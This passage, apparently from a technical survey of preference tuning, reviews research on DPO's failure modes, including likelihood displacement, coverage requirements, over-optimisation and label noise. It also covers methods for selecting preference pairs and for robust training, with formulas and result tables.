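The most extreme result came from competitive programming. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B, a Meta model for writing code, on correct and incorrect programs from a public dataset. After SFT, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could write 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. After DPO, it solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless fragments. People had written the programs in the pairs, so response shift probably contributed. But it can't be the whole explanation, because repeated rounds of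 DPO with newly generated programs reached only 3.2%, while PPO reached 22.4%.

On a safety dataset, response shift seems to have mattered more. DPO alone produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Running SFT first on the safe answers from the preference data, which makes the policy's own answers more like those in the pairs, raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5%. The paper concludes that PPO beats DPO in every experiment, but the later comparison by Karouzos and colleagues was less one-sided.

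### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In the runaway policy, A's probability fell from 0.40 to 0.09 even though the judge had chosen it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers or interference between pairs. Razin's team therefore trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers, where those explanations could not apply, and displacement still occurred.

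The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In one test, the chosen answer was "No" and the rejected answer was "Never". The probability that OLMo-1B, a small Allen Institute model, gave to "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Variants of "Yes" were among the words whose probability rose most.

This happens because of how a language model scores the next word. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and stores a list of the same length for every word in its vocabulary. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product). Training with DPO on a pair of one-word responses moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's list, so any word whose list points in that direction gets a higher score.

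An invented example shows how "Yes" can benefit. Each word has two numbers, one for how negative it is and the other for how ordinary it is as a reply.

| Word | Negative | Ordinary | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Yes | −2 | 1 | +3 |

"No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which means less negative and more ordinary. A step in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, so the margin grows by 2 and the loss falls. "Yes" fits the direction best and gains 3. Because both answers in the pair are negative, subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that points away from negativity. (Training also changes the words' own lists, which pushes "No" back up to some extent. The example leaves this out.)

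For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement. To test this, the team trained models on separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five levels of the score. The probability of the chosen answers rose at low levels and fell at high ones, with larger drops at higher levels. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

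The same effect undid part of a model's safety training. Razin's team wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They had it write two answers to each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and preferred refusals to compliance. When both answers were refusals, as they were for over 70% of the prompts, a reward model picked the better one. DPO on the resulting pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on held-out prompts. The model had written both answers in every pair, so using a model's own answers does not prevent displacement.

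A further experiment supports the explanation. The team trained the model on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. These tended to pair a refusal with a harmful answer, and training on them raised the refusal rate. When the team kept more than about 15% of the pairs, the refusal rate fell again.

Displacement is often harmless, and some of it is unavoidable. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers often use the chosen answers for SFT before they start DPO. The reference model then already fits those answers closely, so moving the trained model away from it usually makes them less likely on average. In their experiments, win rates first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, then declined.

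Making both answers in a pair less likely can even be desirable. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) considers data in which both answers to a prompt are mediocre. A good policy should shift probability from both to a better answer that the dataset lacks. DPO can do this if the network generalises in the right way, but the pairs alone do not ensure that it will.

### How much of the answer space the data must cover

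Song and colleagues use the idea of coverage to explain why DPO can go wrong where RLHF does not. They assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, and ask how much more likely a policy could make any answer than the reference model does:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage means that this holds, with one finite $C$, for every possible policy. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

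The three-answer example has global coverage with $C = 5$, since the rarest answer has a reference probability of 0.2 and no policy can give it more than 1. Its problem is that one pair is too few. If developers sampled more pairs from the reference model, about a third would compare answer C with A or B, and the runaway policy would soon have a high loss unless judges liked answer C. Real text has far more possible answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ answers of just ten tokens. Some of these must have a reference probability of $10^{-47}$ or less, so $C$ would have to be at least $10^{47}$. No dataset could include more than a tiny fraction of these answers.

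Song's team prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee finding the best policy, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF. If RLHF's KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, the reward model needs to be accurate only on answers that policies in that range generate. DPO does not enforce this closeness, and with partial coverage its policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be infinite.

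Song and colleagues' proof is stronger than the one by Xu and colleagues because it does not need to assume that the learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong or that judges always make the same choice.

Local coverage is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. A policy could give 1% of its probability to an answer whose reference probability was $10^{-20}$. Its KL divergence from the reference model would be only about 0.4, yet that answer would have become $10^{18}$ times as likely. RLHF can therefore stay close to the reference model on average and still produce answers on which nobody has checked the reward model. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that DPO usually fails.

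More recent theory suggests that the need for global coverage comes from DPO itself and not from using a fixed dataset. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) compare plain DPO with a cautious method that combines several DPO-style models. With plain DPO, the data may have to cover every policy under consideration, and if it doesn't, the result can be much worse than a policy the data covers well. The cautious method needs the data to cover only the policy it is trying to match.

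Earlier cautious methods had similar guarantees, but they needed either the probability of each answer under the process that generated the data or a model close to that process. Developers often lack this information. For example, proprietary models such as GPT-4 wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback, and outsiders cannot see the probabilities those models gave their answers. The proof by Barla and colleagues does not need this information, but it applies only to a finite table of prompts and answers, so it does not cover how learning about one prompt changes the answers to another.

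### When more training makes answers worse

Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves the training objective but makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy reward model on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the proxy and tracked how the fixed model's scores changed. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would show the same pattern.

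Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, runs with a weak constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and their summaries got worse over the rest of the pass.

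Gao's team had proposed a formula for this kind of curve, and it fits the new results fairly well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the win rate is roughly

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its prediction error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ does about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the hump.

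Model size and the choice of loss both affected over-optimisation. The smallest model started to get worse almost immediately. IPO, which pulls the margin back when it grows too large, degraded less than DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. In smaller models, answer length also explained more of the implicit reward. Correcting the loss for length did not stop performance from rising and then falling.

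The peak is hard to spot from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. Barla and colleagues also warn that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide to when to stop training.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single preference pair to choose a path through a tree with three branches at each step, to check that the problem was not specific to large language models. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial amount of probability to paths that were not in the data. The language model experiments were also small, because the team lacked the resources to test larger models. The results suggest that bigger models are less vulnerable, but they don't show whether the problem disappears at larger sizes.

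### Why preference tuning generalises at all

Preference tuning works on new prompts, even though the loss fixes little outside the dataset, because the network uses shared features to represent different prompts. Training on one prompt therefore affects others, for the same reason that an update on A and B can move C.

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analyse this question for one-word answers. In their example, the model learns to answer "Yes" to statements a cautious person would agree with, such as "I prefer to play it safe", and "No" to statements they would not, such as "I enjoy taking large risks". It then has to respond to a new statement about secure investments.

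Let $g(x)$ be the features that the network computes for a prompt $x$, and suppose that training changes only the last layer, which turns features into word scores. Represent each word by a list with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Each training step then adds a multiple of $(y_{w,i} - y_{l,i})\, g(x_i)^\top$ to the last layer for every pair $i$. For a new prompt $\tilde{x}$ with better answer $\tilde{y}_w$ and worse answer $\tilde{y}_l$, the margin grows at a rate proportional to

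$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-\beta\rho_i)\; \big[(\tilde{y}_w - \tilde{y}_l) \cdot (y_{w,i} - y_{l,i})\big]\; \big[g(\tilde{x}) \cdot g(x_i)\big]$$

Three things determine how much a training pair affects the model's behaviour on the new prompt. The weight $\sigma(-\beta\rho_i)$ is larger for pairs the model has not yet learned well. The first bracket compares the answers and is 2 if both prompts call for "Yes" over "No", −2 if they call for opposite answers, and 0 if they have no answer in common. The second bracket measures how similar the two prompts' features are.

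Suppose every feature vector has length 1, and the dot product between the features of a training prompt and a new prompt is 0.8. If both prompts need the same answer, a training step that raises the margin on the training prompt by 1 raises it by 0.8 on the new one. If the dot product is 0 instead, the new prompt's margin doesn't change. If the dot product is 0.8 but the prompts need opposite answers, the new prompt's margin falls by 0.8. A model that learns to refuse a question about killing a person could therefore also refuse one about killing a frozen computer program.

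Im and Li then ask when the model will rank new pairs correctly. They assume $K$ concepts, such as caution or honesty, each with one cluster of prompts that express the concept and one of prompts that express its opposite. The concepts' directions in feature space are orthogonal, and all prompts in a cluster have the same correct and incorrect answer. With $Q$ training examples per cluster, and subject to limits on the spread of each cluster and on how often concepts share answer words, a finite amount of training ranks every training pair correctly with high probability. The simplified bound on the error rate for new prompts from the same clusters is

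$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. Even with a single concept, getting it below 1 takes more than five billion examples per cluster. The simplified formula therefore can't be used to decide how many pairs to collect, though the paper's appendix has a tighter version.

The theory is more useful for predicting trends. It implies that margins grow more slowly when the same amount of training covers more concepts. Im and Li found this when they trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personality traits. Margins grew more slowly with more traits, both on the training statements and on new ones.

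### Guarantees when some labels are wrong

Human labels contain mistakes. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that over 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, both when each label is flipped with the same probability $\varepsilon$ and when close calls are more likely to be wrong.

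The setting is again simple. There are two groups of prompts and two one-word answers, and the right answer for one group is the wrong one for the other. All feature lists have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, where each group clusters around its own central direction. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly the groups cluster. If $N$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the number of features and the two central directions are far enough apart, then with high probability a short period of training keeps the error rate on new prompts below

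$$c\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad \text{provided} \quad \varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The error bound does not depend on $\varepsilon$. As long as the noise stays below the limit, the model can rank almost all new pairs correctly, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones and the errors largely cancel out. More data and tighter clusters bring the limit closer to one half, at which point the labels carry no information.

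When the groups are less distinct, the number of pairs needed to keep the error low grows at least in proportion to $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. By that rule, 25% label noise requires about four times as many pairs as clean labels, and 40% noise requires 25 times as many.

Im and Li tested the predictions on yes-or-no questions about a model's supposed attitudes, deliberately flipping some labels. Llama-3.1-8B separated the two groups of statements much more clearly for some attitudes than for others. When the separation was clearer, accuracy stayed high with a larger share of wrong labels. The instruction-tuned version separated the groups better and tolerated more wrong labels, while a smaller Llama model did worse on both. The share of wrong labels that training can tolerate therefore depends partly on the model.

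### How far this theory fits open-ended requests

These guarantees apply to new prompts from the same groups as the training prompts, so they do not cover prompt shift. Im and Li acknowledge in the 2024 paper that similarity between features may mean little when the training set represents a new prompt poorly.

Assuming one-word answers is a bigger simplification, because in a longer answer an early change alters all the features that follow. Im and Li also derived an equation for longer answers, but they do not prove a guarantee for them. Similarity between features still appears in every term of this equation, but it has further terms that depend on how likely the model is to produce each token at each position.

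The theorems also measure only ranking errors, so even the runaway policy counts as a success. Coverage theory does address the quality of what the policy writes, but no real dataset comes close to meeting its requirements for DPO.

Im and Li suggest measuring how well a model separates the groups before training, and choosing a noise-resistant loss if it separates them poorly. This is straightforward for yes-or-no statements, which fall into two known groups. Open-ended requests have no such groups, so a developer would have to compare the features of chosen and rejected answers instead. In many chat datasets, both answers are competent replies to the same question, and the model may barely separate them even when the labels are right.

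## How many preference pairs are enough, and which ones matter?

The theoretical bounds are far too loose to use for deciding how many pairs to collect, so developers have to rely on experiments. Some experiments vary the size of the dataset, and others vary the rule for choosing pairs.

### More prompts or more pairs per prompt

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute, compares two ways of enlarging a preference dataset. Adding pairs with new prompts noticeably improved scores on several benchmarks, but adding pairs for the same prompts did not. The UltraFeedback dataset has four answers to each prompt, enough for six different pairs. Training on 383,000 pairs from 64,000 prompts gave about the same average score as training on 64,000 pairs from those prompts, with slightly lower scores on AlpacaEval, school mathematics and reading comprehension.

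All six pairs come from the same four ratings, so going from one pair to six adds only two answers. Nobody collected new answers or ratings for those prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that extra judgements on old prompts are worthless.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) shows a similar pattern with very few pairs in a sonnet-writing task. With 65 pairs on prompts that SFT had not used, DPO improved the score by 0.28 points, where SFT alone reached about 41.5. With 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, DPO never improved on SFT. Differences this small could easily be noise.

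New prompts do not always help either. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu model averaged 62.27 across benchmarks when trained on the best data mix, but 61.55 when WildChat prompts that SFT had not used were added. Pairs written specifically for mathematics and code did not improve those skills, though pairs about following precise instructions did improve that skill. The final mixes contained 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

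### The right size depends on the training settings

Ettinger and colleagues varied the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of preference pairs when training Olmo 3. Performance rose to a peak, which depended on the task, then fell with further tuning. They chose 150,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, fewer than for the larger Think model or for Instruct.

A larger dataset usually means more updates, so a plot of score against dataset size mixes the effect of the extra pairs with the effect of longer training. Scores could fall as the dataset grows because of over-optimisation, even if every added pair was good.

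The learning rate can even reverse a comparison between datasets. The Tulu team trained its 70-billion-parameter model on an earlier mix and on the final one, with these average scores:

| Learning rate | Earlier mix | Final mix |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The earlier mix looks better at the higher rate, but the final mix beats it by more than three points at the lower rate. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five public preference datasets using the same training procedure, which removes many differences between studies. But the same settings may suit one dataset better than another.

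Gains can also flatten early when the model learns much the same thing from every example, as it did from the machine-written news summaries in Karouzos and colleagues' experiment.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

If labels are expensive, it makes sense to collect them for the prompts that will teach the model most. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find those prompts. A model asked whether it is an AI assistant gives much the same answer each time, so it learns little from a comparison of two answers. If asked how to hack a computer, it might refuse one time and give instructions the next, and a judge would clearly prefer one of those answers.

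To measure this, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt (five in the experiments) and a reward model scores them. The estimated chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is $\hat p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these chances from one half:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}[x] = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\hat p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

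It ranges from 0, when all the answers score the same, to a limit of 0.25. Three invented prompts show how it differs from a simpler measure, the gap between the best and worst scores.

| Scores of the five answers | Largest gap | Preference variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.093 |
| 2, 2, 0, −2, −2 | 4 | 0.151 |

The last two prompts have the same gap, but preference variance is higher for the one whose answers differ throughout. If the reward model has overrated one answer, the gap is badly misleading and the variance somewhat less so.

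Low variance should mean a weak training signal because opposing labels cancel. Suppose judges prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $p$. At the start of DPO, the average update from their picks is proportional to

$$\beta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(g_1 - g_2)$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the directions in which the weights must move to make each answer more likely. When $p$ is near one half for every pair, almost nothing is left after averaging.

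Guo and colleagues prove more generally that the size of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth halves this bound. The constant grows with $\beta$, the maximum answer length and the sensitivity of the model's scores to its weights. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a prompt with high variance can still have a small gradient.

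The proof has a serious gap, however. It samples both answers from the policy without using a judge's label, and it computes the variance from the policy's implicit reward. At the start of training that reward is zero for every answer, so the variance is zero for every prompt and the bound implies that nothing can be learned. In practice, DPO learns from the first step because its pairs are labelled with the winning answer. A further theorem uses the reward model's variance instead, but adds error terms that can be far larger than 0.25. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

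### What the variance experiments found

Guo and colleagues trained models on the highest-variance half of each prompt set, a random half and the lowest-variance half. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
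| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest half came first every time, and it also came first on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Each score typically has a standard error of one to two points, so the consistent result across rows is stronger evidence than any single row.

Training on the lowest half of the UltraFeedback prompts, the supposedly uninformative ones, raised Llama's win rate by 10.0 points from 24.8%, almost as much as the 11.4 points gained from the informative prompts. One likely reason is that the team always used the reward model's highest-scoring answer as chosen and its lowest-scoring answer as rejected, so near-ties did not produce conflicting labels that could cancel out.

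With UltraFeedback's original answer pairs, Llama did better when trained on the top 10% of prompts than on all of them.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top 10% by variance | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Full set, best checkpoint | 32.5 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Full set, end of training | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

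The small set's lead over the best full-data checkpoint is between 0.5 and 1.8 points, which could again be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't include a random 10% of the data, which might have done just as well. The small run may have won partly because it stopped sooner. The team tested the full-data run only every 2,000 steps, and by the first test it had already processed more than five times as many pairs as the small run did in total.

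The method needs fewer labels but doesn't reduce computing, since the model must first write five answers to every prompt in the pool. It also needs a reward model trained on preference judgements. Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but a language model produced the ratings.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random selection in online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. Random selection was hard to beat, which is a reason to include a random baseline in offline studies as well.

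### Choosing pairs by rating gap

Another approach ranks pairs by the gap between the two answers' ratings. Researchers often call this gap the margin, but "rating gap" avoids confusion with DPO's margin $\rho$. Pairs with a small rating gap count as difficult, and several methods from 2025 discard them because their labels may be wrong or they may cause likelihood displacement.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue for keeping preference pairs whose two responses have similar ratings. About half the pairs in both UltraFeedback and the 7,000-pair Argilla set have a rating gap below 1, so a strict filter would discard a lot of data. The researchers first confirmed that these pairs are a problem for DPO. When they used it to train Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as the pairs got harder.

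Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs with clear gaps, starting with the largest. It then runs SFT on the chosen answers from the remaining pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, the SFT stage used 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs. The table compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO and with SelectiveDPO, a 2025 method that discards pairs on which a trained DPO model has a high loss.

| Llama-3-8B after | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
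|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on two benchmarks but was clearly worse than DPO on Arena-Hard. Its results also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 6.5, and raising it to 1.5, which moved about half the data to SFT, lowered the score to 3.8, almost exactly the model's starting score. The evidence therefore supports using SFT only on the closest tenth or so of the pairs, not on every doubtful one. On the Argilla pairs, DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 2.9%, while MixDPO raised it to 9.2%.

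These findings conflict less than they seem to. Preference variance is measured for a prompt, using answers the current model writes, whereas a rating gap is measured for one recorded pair, often written by other models. A prompt can have high variance and still have a recorded pair with close ratings if both answers happen to be good. Guo's and Pang's teams both found that DPO gains less from close pairs. The remaining disagreement is over whether to discard those pairs or train on them differently.

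Guo's team compared the two kinds of measure directly. Choosing prompts by variance beat choosing them by the largest reward gap in all six tests, by 0.4 to 2.1 points of length-controlled win rate. The team states that the advantage grows as the reward model gets weaker, but it was largest with the middle-sized of the three reward models.

A rating gap is also a poor guide to likelihood displacement, because two answers that the model represents very differently can receive the same rating.

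### A better chosen answer or a worse rejected one?

Pairs with a large rating gap usually have a good chosen answer, so the gap itself may contribute little to their success. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate the two effects. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on different combinations. The results below are for about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. MMLU tests knowledge with exam questions, IFEval tests precise instruction-following, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

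| Training (chosen / rejected) | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| DPO, low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| DPO, high / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| DPO, best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| DPO, best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst raised it by only 2.9. Because a better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers when the rejected one stays the same, a further experiment tested the two effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held nearly constant, but widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers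 were held constant.

Their theory points the same way. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, and the two answers in a pair are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the reference model writes the rejected answers, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO just imitates the chosen answers. Kim and colleagues add that, in a simplified model, training pushes on an answer in proportion to how often it appears in the data. A few excellent answers among many mediocre ones therefore have little effect.

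The rejected answers improved scores mainly on benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark. Imitating the best answers (the last row of the table) did almost as well on AlpacaEval 2 as DPO, but DPO with the worst answers as rejected scored more than three points higher on MMLU and IFEval, and five points higher on TruthfulQA.

The source of the rejected answers also matters. When Pan's team replaced a tenth of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model being trained, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the chosen answers were poor, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

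### Can weak answers teach a stronger model?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) makes the opposite case, that chosen answers need not be better than what the model being trained already writes, as long as they are clearly better than the rejected ones. Olmo 3's preference data uses this idea, pairing answers from a large and a small Qwen model. To test the hypothesis, the researchers built 21 datasets from the same 100,000 Tulu 3 prompts, varying the quality of the chosen answers and the gap between chosen and rejected answers.

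Pan's formula allows this. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024 over an answer equally common in both. DPO can therefore exaggerate a difference beyond anything in the chosen answers, which may help or hurt depending on what the difference is.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how it can go wrong. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, their habits of style predict the label. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the first model's answers and $p_r$ of the second's. A rule that looks only at that feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

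$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, preferring bullet points matches the preference label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this figure. When the pairs come from many models, bullet points appear sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one, so they predict the label less well.

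The experiments fit this explanation. Training on data from many models, ranked by a language model, raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model by 4.8 points. With the same prompts, datasets built from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss in most cases. The larger model in each fixed pair wrote higher-quality answers, so good chosen answers alone were not enough.

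### Is less data really better?

The strongest claims for small subsets rest on narrow tests. Guo and colleagues used two chat benchmarks, and Pang and colleagues used three. A language model scores the responses in all of them, and one, AlpacaEval 2, has only 805 prompts. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects 30,000 pairs from a pool of 259,000, tests safety and robustness. By contrast, *Tulu 3* tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction following and safety, and found that a wider range of prompts helped.

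Chat scores can improve while other skills decline, so training can look successful if only chat scores are reported. When Pan's team trained on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, another public dataset, the best pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 chat score from 12.7 to 20.9 but lowered IFEval from 74.3 to 72.3. Pairs with poor chosen answers still raised AlpacaEval 2 to 15.2, but they lowered IFEval to 66.5.

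Selection can also narrow the range of requests in the data. Neither preference variance nor the rating gap measures variety, so the top 10% could come mostly from a few kinds of prompt. Selecting for high variance can also discard prompts that the model answers badly. If all five answers to a question about tenancy law are equally poor, the variance is zero and the method drops the prompt, even though a good answer from another source could have taught the model something.

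A fair test would compare the chosen subset with a random one of the same size, tune the learning rate for each, and include the kinds of request that the selection removed.

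## Can the loss be made cautious about what the data does not cover?

A fixed dataset of preference pairs, however well chosen, omits most of what users will ask and most of what a model might answer. Researchers have therefore also changed the loss, so that training depends less on the pairs being a complete and accurate sample. Distributionally robust methods train the policy to do well on data that differs somewhat from the pairs. Pessimistic methods score answers low when the pairs provide little evidence about them.

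### Training for the worst nearby dataset

Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss on the recorded pairs. A distributionally robust method minimises the average loss on the worst dataset within a set distance of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\; D(Q,P)\le r} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_\theta\big]$$

Here $P$ is the training data, $Q$ is an altered version of it, $D$ measures how different the two are, and $\ell_\theta$ is the DPO loss on one pair. The radius $r$ limits how much $Q$ can differ from $P$, and a radius of zero gives ordinary DPO. The methods differ mainly in which alterations they allow.

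Group-robust optimisation lets the mix of known groups vary within a limit and trains on the mix with the highest loss. Suppose 90% of the pairs concern programming and 10% concern health, with average losses of 0.3 and 0.8. The overall loss is 0.35. If the shares can move by up to 20 percentage points, the worst mix is 70% programming and 30% health, with a loss of 0.45. Training on that mix gives the health pairs more weight. Someone has to sort the data into groups first, and the method cannot prepare the policy for a group that the data lacks.

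*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that need no groups. One of them, KLDPO, lets the frequency of each pair vary and measures the change with a KL divergence. In the worst case, pair $i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss. With $\tau = 1$, three pairs with losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 get 17%, 26% and 57% of the weight. The experiments on larger models used values of $\tau$ from 0.005 to 0.1. At those values, by the published formula, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets between 2.7 and nearly 500 million times its weight. KLDPO emphasises high-loss pairs whether the loss is high because the pair represents a neglected kind of request or because its label is wrong.

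The other method, WDPO, considers datasets in which each pair has been replaced by a similar one. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one dataset into another. Finding the worst such dataset is impractical for a language model, so WDPO adds a penalty when small changes to the examples would change the loss sharply. This depends on a sensible definition of "similar", and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that the distance may not match human ideas of similarity. Adding "not" to a question barely changes its wording but can reverse which answer is better.

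| Method | What it lets vary |
|---|---|
| Group-robust optimisation | The share of each known group |
| KLDPO | The frequency of each pair |
| WDPO | The content of each pair, within a small distance |
| Dr. DPO | The reliability of the pairs, to limit damage from noisy data |
| TPO | The mix of groups, the prompts within each group and the labels |

### Preparing for three shifts at once

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, argue that the mix of groups, the prompts within a group, and how people judge the same two answers can all change at once between training and use. TPO (tri-level preference optimisation) has a separate radius for each change.

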